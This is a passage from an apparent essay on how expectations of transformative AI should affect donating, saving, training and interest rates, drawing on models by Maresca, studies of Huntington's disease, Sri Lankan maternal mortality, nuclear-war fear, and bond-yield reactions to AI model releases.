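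Newcomers also change what an early gift should buy. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that large new funders will at first choose among existing organisations, so small donors should start new ones before the money arrives. Suppose an organisation will waste a fifth of a later £1 million unless it first gets a £100,000 grant to hire managers. The grant saves £200,000 if the money comes before the event. If there is a 70% chance of newcomers in two years and the median time to the event is seven years, the grant's expected value is about £115,000, slightly more than the value of spending £100,000 directly on work of the same quality. If the median is three years, the expected value falls to about £88,000, and the donor should fund the direct work instead.

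Some projects will stay short of money even if many new donors arrive. METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without damaging its independence as an evaluator. In the United States, no individual may give a political candidate more than about $7,000, so one rich donor can't replace a thousand ordinary ones. A donor who expects new donors to neglect a project has no reason to give sooner because of them, and might do well to save for it.

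The donor and the researcher may need opposite advice. Suppose that in two years there will be ten times as much money in her field, while the number of people grows by 21% a year. In a simple model where the good done is proportional to the square root of money times people, an extra pound will then do 38% as much good as it does today, but an extra capable person will do 2.6 times as much. The donor should then give now, and the researcher has a stronger reason to finish her training, provided the event leaves her time to use it. Trammell expects such imbalances to be temporary, since people can use money to recruit staff, but in a field short of experienced supervisors, recruitment could take longer than the time left.

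### Why an expected upheaval can make people save more

Competition between people can even reverse the usual effect of a short horizon. If the event will make money useless, a person should spend more before it comes. But if her money will determine how much she owns afterwards, she has a reason to save.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over all human work. They all have the same wealth and the same forecast, and don't know when AI will arrive. Before it does, productivity grows by 1.8% a year and they earn wages. On the day it arrives, growth jumps to 30% a year and AI systems replace every worker. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the income from it now goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that control is proportional to

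(its wealth / average wealth)^φ

where φ measures how strongly wealth affects control. (Maresca writes it as λ, which stands for the hazard rate elsewhere in this discussion.) With φ at 0, every household gets an equal share. With φ at 1, a household that is 10% richer controls 10% more AI labour, and with higher values the richest take nearly everything.

Saving now pays twice, because capital earns its normal return and also buys a larger share of future wages. In the household's savings decision, the extra benefit of one more unit of capital is

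chance that AI arrives next year × (φ / its capital) × value of all the later wages

where the household counts later wages for less if it will be richer by then. Suppose a household has £100,000, and its share of AI labour would be worth £1 million to it today if AI arrived next year. With φ at 1, saving another £1,000 raises its wealth by 1% and its share by £10,000. If there is a 2% chance that AI arrives next year, the expected gain is £200, or an extra return of 20%.

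But everyone else has the same idea. If all households save 1% more, each ends up with the same share as before and has given up some consumption. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

The next table gives the interest rates that Maresca calculates for the first year, using two forecasts of AI's arrival. One is based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates and the other on Metaculus, which gave a higher probability of arrival in the next few years.

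| Effect of wealth on control (φ) | Cotra: one-year loan | Cotra: thirty-year loan | Metaculus: one-year loan | Metaculus: thirty-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

In the top row, long-term rates rise only because people expect to be much richer. They would like to borrow against that future, and they save so little that they use up capital for the first five to twelve years. Competition for control reverses this, and with φ at 1, households save about 80% of everything the economy produces. Most of the change happens as φ goes from 0 to 1. On the Metaculus forecast, that step adds 13 percentage points to the one-year rate, while going from 1 to 4 adds only about two more.

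Nobody saves 80% of output, and Maresca calls the figure extreme. Real households can't cut their spending that much, disagree about AI and mostly don't think about it. A government that taxed the owners of AI and shared the proceeds would bring φ closer to 0 and remove much of the reason to compete. In the model, AI also replaces every worker at once, whereas a gradual change would give people time to adjust.

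The high interest rates depend on a more technical assumption that only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. Money lent out doesn't count, so lenders demand a high rate to make up for the share they give up. If loans counted in the same way as company stock, lenders wouldn't need the extra interest, and the rate would follow the return on capital, which falls as people save more. The prediction that people save more is therefore more robust than the prediction that interest rates rise.

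The incentive also applies only to some kinds of capacity. A household in the model gains from owning capital when AI arrives, but gains nothing from a degree, because AI takes over all the work the degree would have led to. Someone who believed the model would save a lot but do little training. A donor who believed it would also have a selfish reason to put off giving, and might justify the delay to herself as patience.

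A risk of extinction has the opposite effect. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of human extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in avoiding it. Maresca leaves catastrophe out. If AI had an even chance of killing everyone when it arrived, the extra return in the £100,000 example would fall from 20% to 10%, and the household would add one percentage point to its discount rate for the chance of dying. Saving would still look attractive, because the household's fear of losing its wages would outweigh its fear of not living to spend the money. That would change if the household thought that AI was very likely to be fatal or that wealth would buy little control.

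## Do people and markets with a shorter horizon invest less?

Households in Maresca's model save more when they expect AI to take over their work, while people in Growiec and Prettner's model invest less when they fear extinction. We can't tell from theory which response is larger in practice. The best evidence comes from people whose own lives became shorter or longer while the world around them carried on as usual. An upheaval that affects everybody is harder to study because it leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

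### Shorter and longer lives

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually begins in middle age and is eventually fatal. Each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people with and without the mutation who had started with the same risk. Those with the mutation completed less education and less job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy went with about 10% lower college attendance, an elasticity of around 1.0. An earlier working paper gave an elasticity of 0.4 for finishing college.

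The comparison is strong because people inherit the mutation by chance. A parent's illness can't easily explain the difference, since people without the mutation may also have had a sick parent. But early symptoms might explain part of it, because they could make studying harder regardless of what a student expected of her future.

A short horizon changes people's plans only if they believe in it, too. NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012) describes another study by the same researchers, in which many people at risk of Huntington's avoided an accurate and fairly cheap test. Those who hadn't taken it put their chance of having the disease well below the true figure. People may avoid thinking about AI in the same way, which would leave their career plans unchanged even if the danger to those plans were large.

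Women's horizons lengthened in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when deaths in childbirth fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per hundred births as the government expanded free maternity care, provided ambulances and sprayed against malaria. Women had about five children each, so the earlier rate meant roughly a 9% chance of dying in childbirth over a lifetime. In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney use this change to study schooling. They test whether girls' schooling rose more than boys', and compare the country's 19 districts to see whether the difference was greater where childbirth became much safer. They also make comparisons with adults who were too old to go back to school.

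Safer childbirth added 1.5 years, or about 4%, to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65. As a result, girls' literacy rose by one percentage point and their schooling by 0.17 years, or 4%. These figures imply that a 1% increase in expected years of life raises education by 0.6% to 1.0%.

The effect was small compared with the other changes under way. In the age groups that Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney studied, literacy rose by nearly 15 points among girls and 11 among boys, so longer lives explain about a third of the girls' extra gain. The estimate also depends on the assumption that girls in the most dangerous districts, which improved most, were not catching up for some other reason. The share of 5- to 24-year-olds in school rose more for males than for females, probably because girls gained mainly in primary schools and boys in secondary schools.

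Both studies support the break-even test's prediction that people train less when their horizon is shorter, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how large the effect would be for AI. Suppose a student who expected a forty-year career now expects only ten years of work before the event. With an elasticity of 1.0, students like her would be 25% as likely to go to college as before. With 0.6 the figure would be 44%, and with 0.4 it would be 57%. All three figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, since the Sri Lankan girls' horizons changed by only 4%. The Huntington's evidence also differs from the AI case, because a carrier knows that until she falls ill, a degree will lead to much the same job and wage as it does for her classmates. A student who expects AI can't assume that, because AI may change what the degree is worth years before the event.

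### Did the fear of nuclear war reduce saving?

Nuclear war is the closest thing to transformative AI that economists have studied in this way, because it would have cancelled almost everyone's plans at once. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% by 1989.

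An even chance of war within ten years corresponds to a constant hazard of 6.9% a year. If war would have made savings useless, a dollar due in thirty years should have been worth only an eighth as much to these people as a dollar in hand, before any other discounting. Yet millions of Americans kept paying into pensions. Some of them presumably expected to survive a war with their savings, and others may have given a pollster a number they didn't use when making plans.

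Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, found that Americans saved less at times when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. He added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for saving, including the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves nearer to midnight when it thinks the danger has grown. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, he compares countries and estimates that the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10% higher.

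That estimate is too large to take literally. If the 10% means ten percentage points, the fall in fear between 1983 and 1989 should have raised American saving by more than nine points, but American households saved a slightly smaller share of their income at the end of the 1980s than in 1983. Either other influences on saving must have outweighed any effect of the decline in fear, or the comparison between countries must have reflected some other difference between them.

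Russett and Slemrod studied individuals instead, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running down their savings. They also planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The pattern remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

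This survey is better evidence than the national totals because everyone in it faced the same economy. But the fear, unlike the Huntington's mutation, was not assigned at random. Someone who has just lost her job may save less and feel gloomier about the world, and a questionnaire can only partly separate the effect of the gloom from the effect of the job loss. A survey that followed the same people as their fears changed would help, though whatever changed their fears might also change their saving. For example, *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller 1979) shows that fear of war rose and fell with international crises, which can also raise the price of oil, increase military spending or make people stock up on food.

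People who expect a war but think they will survive it could even save more, since they would need the money afterwards. The surveys measure only the combined effect of this motive and the fear of not surviving, which reduces saving, so a small overall effect could be the result of two large ones that nearly cancel.

Differences between individuals also can't show what would happen if everyone became afraid at the same time. One person saving less doesn't change interest rates, but if everyone tries to save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates, which persuade some people to keep saving. A shared fear might therefore show up more clearly in interest rates than in the amount saved.

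### Why AI might raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the rate after subtracting inflation. In the ideal economy behind the Ramsey rule, it equals the discount rate. If the event would make money useless, the hazard is added as well:

real interest rate = δ + λ + η × expected consumption growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in January 2023 to argue that the prospect of either very good or very bad AI should raise real interest rates, because in both cases fewer people want to lend. People who expect AI to make them rich will want to borrow and spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect it to kill them will want to spend their savings now because they won't be alive to use them later.

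The two outcomes don't affect rates equally, though. The table shows roughly how much each would add to the yearly real return on a thirty-year bond, assuming η = 1 and no change in growth before the event. If a pound in year thirty is expected to do a fraction W of the good it would have done without the event, the addition is −ln(W)/30.

| Forecast | AI makes money useless | AI makes everyone ten times richer | AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise changes nothing |
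|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, median about 2057 | 2.3 points | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Ord's dates | 3.4 points | 2.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Constant hazard, seven-year median | 9.9 points | 6.4 points | 0.3 points |

A one-in-ten risk of extinction would be hard to detect in the bond market, even if investors were sure that AI was close. The argument works mainly for people who expect great wealth or think that disaster is very likely.

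Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong. They have since found that countries where people expect faster growth tend to have higher real rates over the medium term, which supports the part of the argument about wealth. Halperin was still explaining in March 2026 why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

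### Why it might not

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The Ramsey rule assumes that a richer person gets less from an extra pound, which is plausible if she can only buy more of what she already has. But if AI also creates new things to buy, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, she might get more from an extra pound in 2050 than she does now. She would then want to save for 2050, and rates could stay low despite very fast growth.

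The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets the money. In a newer paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca models an economy in which AI automates most human labour and people differ in what they own. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go mostly to people who own shares and other risky assets, while people who rely on wages have worse prospects and want to hold safe bonds. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. In his earlier model, the race to own capital pushed interest rates up. Maresca reached opposite predictions by changing who owns what, which is a good reason not to infer a date for AI from bond prices.

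A third objection, to the claim about doom, is that people who fear AI might plan for the futures in which they survive, and so save as usual. A card player who is losing reasons similarly when she plays as though the card she needs will come, because nothing she does matters otherwise. But unlike the card player, a saver can enjoy her money before a disaster, so she has a reason to spend more now if she expects one. Whether people do spend more is an open question, and the nuclear surveys suggest only that some do.

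### What happened to bonds when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how investors react to AI news, extending a study they first circulated in July 2025. They measured how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until it pays out, so yields fall when investors bid prices up.

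Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end by about 3%. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop.

Thirty events is a small sample, and many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how often these produced equally large changes. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bond, the chance of a result this extreme was about 4% with a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, and 13% with 30 days. A second method, which shifts the series of bond yields forwards or backwards in time, gave 8% and 15%. On their own, these results are suggestive but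 not strong evidence.

Separating the releases by how forecasts changed makes the pattern clearer. For 17 releases, Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier, and for the other 13 it moved later. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, where the chance of such a result was 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. The second method gave 3% and 12%. The fall remained whichever three releases were dropped, although it was sometimes no longer statistically significant. It also remained after controlling for economic news, stock-market volatility and the tone of press coverage.

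There are still reasons for caution. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 days before the releases. Outside experts had early access to some models, which could explain this, but so could unrelated news. More than half of the dates are in 2025, when the windows overlap heavily. Neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the AI companies, moved in a consistent way. It would be odd if investors learned enough from a new model to revalue thirty-year government debt but not Nvidia's shares.

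### Why would good news for AI lower yields?

If the falls are real, they are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. Andrews and Farboodi calculated how investors' beliefs would have to change to explain the falls, assuming a single typical investor set all prices. With η at 2, each release would have either lowered investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points.

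Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to a fall of about 2.9 percentage points in the yearly hazard. Since a hazard can't fall below zero, investors would need to have started with one of at least 2.9% a year, or a median wait of 24 years or less, and then grown steadily less worried or less hopeful as AI improved. That is hard to believe. The first figure adds up to a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in expected yearly growth, which isn't much easier to believe.

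Andrews and Farboodi also found evidence that a change in the hazard was not the full explanation. If money became useless after the event, ordinary bonds and inflation-protected bonds due on the same date would both pay nothing of value. A change in the chance of that happening should therefore not affect the ratio of their prices. But ordinary bonds with nine or more years to run became more expensive relative to protected ones.

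Maresca's unequal economy offers one explanation, because good news about AI could worry the people who buy safe bonds even as it raises total growth. The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests another, which is that owners of AI shares grow richer and save much of their gains, some of it in government bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes that faster growth would improve US government finances and make the government's debt safer. If that were the main reason, the price of insurance against a government default should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in those prices.

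A follow-up by Daniel Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compared releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves, with releases of open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. This would fit the idea that investors care about who profits from AI, though splitting a few dozen events further leaves little evidence for each group.

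None of these explains why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi think the releases may not have disappointed investors. The average forecast on a different Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, rose 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 "slower" releases, and 1.3 points around the others.

Companies' spending is more direct evidence about investment. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter, who argue that the large sums American technology companies are putting into AI imply high, though very uncertain, expectations of growth. These companies have reason to build data centres sooner if they expect transformative AI sooner, because they expect to own something valuable afterwards.

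Low interest rates should therefore change the donor's forecast only a little. If she gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and thinks low rates are one and a half times as likely if it arrives later, she should lower that chance to 40%. She should lower it by less if she thinks Maresca's newer model is as plausible as the older argument. Investors may also have underestimated AI, as most forecasters did in the 18 months that Todd reviewed.

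### Saving and training among people who expect AI soon

None of these studies surveyed people who expect transformative AI within a few years about how much they save for retirement or whether they have given up a degree. Ord describes people who avoid long projects for fear the work will be wasted, and some animal welfare donors have moved money to quicker work. But people who change their plans because of AI are more likely to talk about it than people who don't, so these anecdotes can't show how common the response is.

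A useful survey would measure saving and training separately. Someone with the Huntington's mutation has reason to do less of both. Someone who thinks AI will replace her but leave property rights intact has reason to train less and save more, as in Maresca's earlier model. If she thinks money will become useless too, she has reason to spend it instead. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous but manageable may train harder so she can work on it. A survey that recorded only the date each person expects would group these people together, and could find no average effect even if all of them had changed their plans.

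It would also have to follow the same people over time. Many of those who expect transformative AI soon are young, well paid or employed in technology, and each of these affects how much people save and study, whatever they believe about AI. Researchers could ask for forecasts every few months and compare them with payroll records of pension contributions. Suppose that after a surprising model release, workers whose forecasts moved earlier cut their contributions by more than colleagues in similar jobs at the same company whose forecasts didn't move. That would be much better evidence than a comparison between AI researchers and the general public, although the two groups of workers might still differ in other ways.
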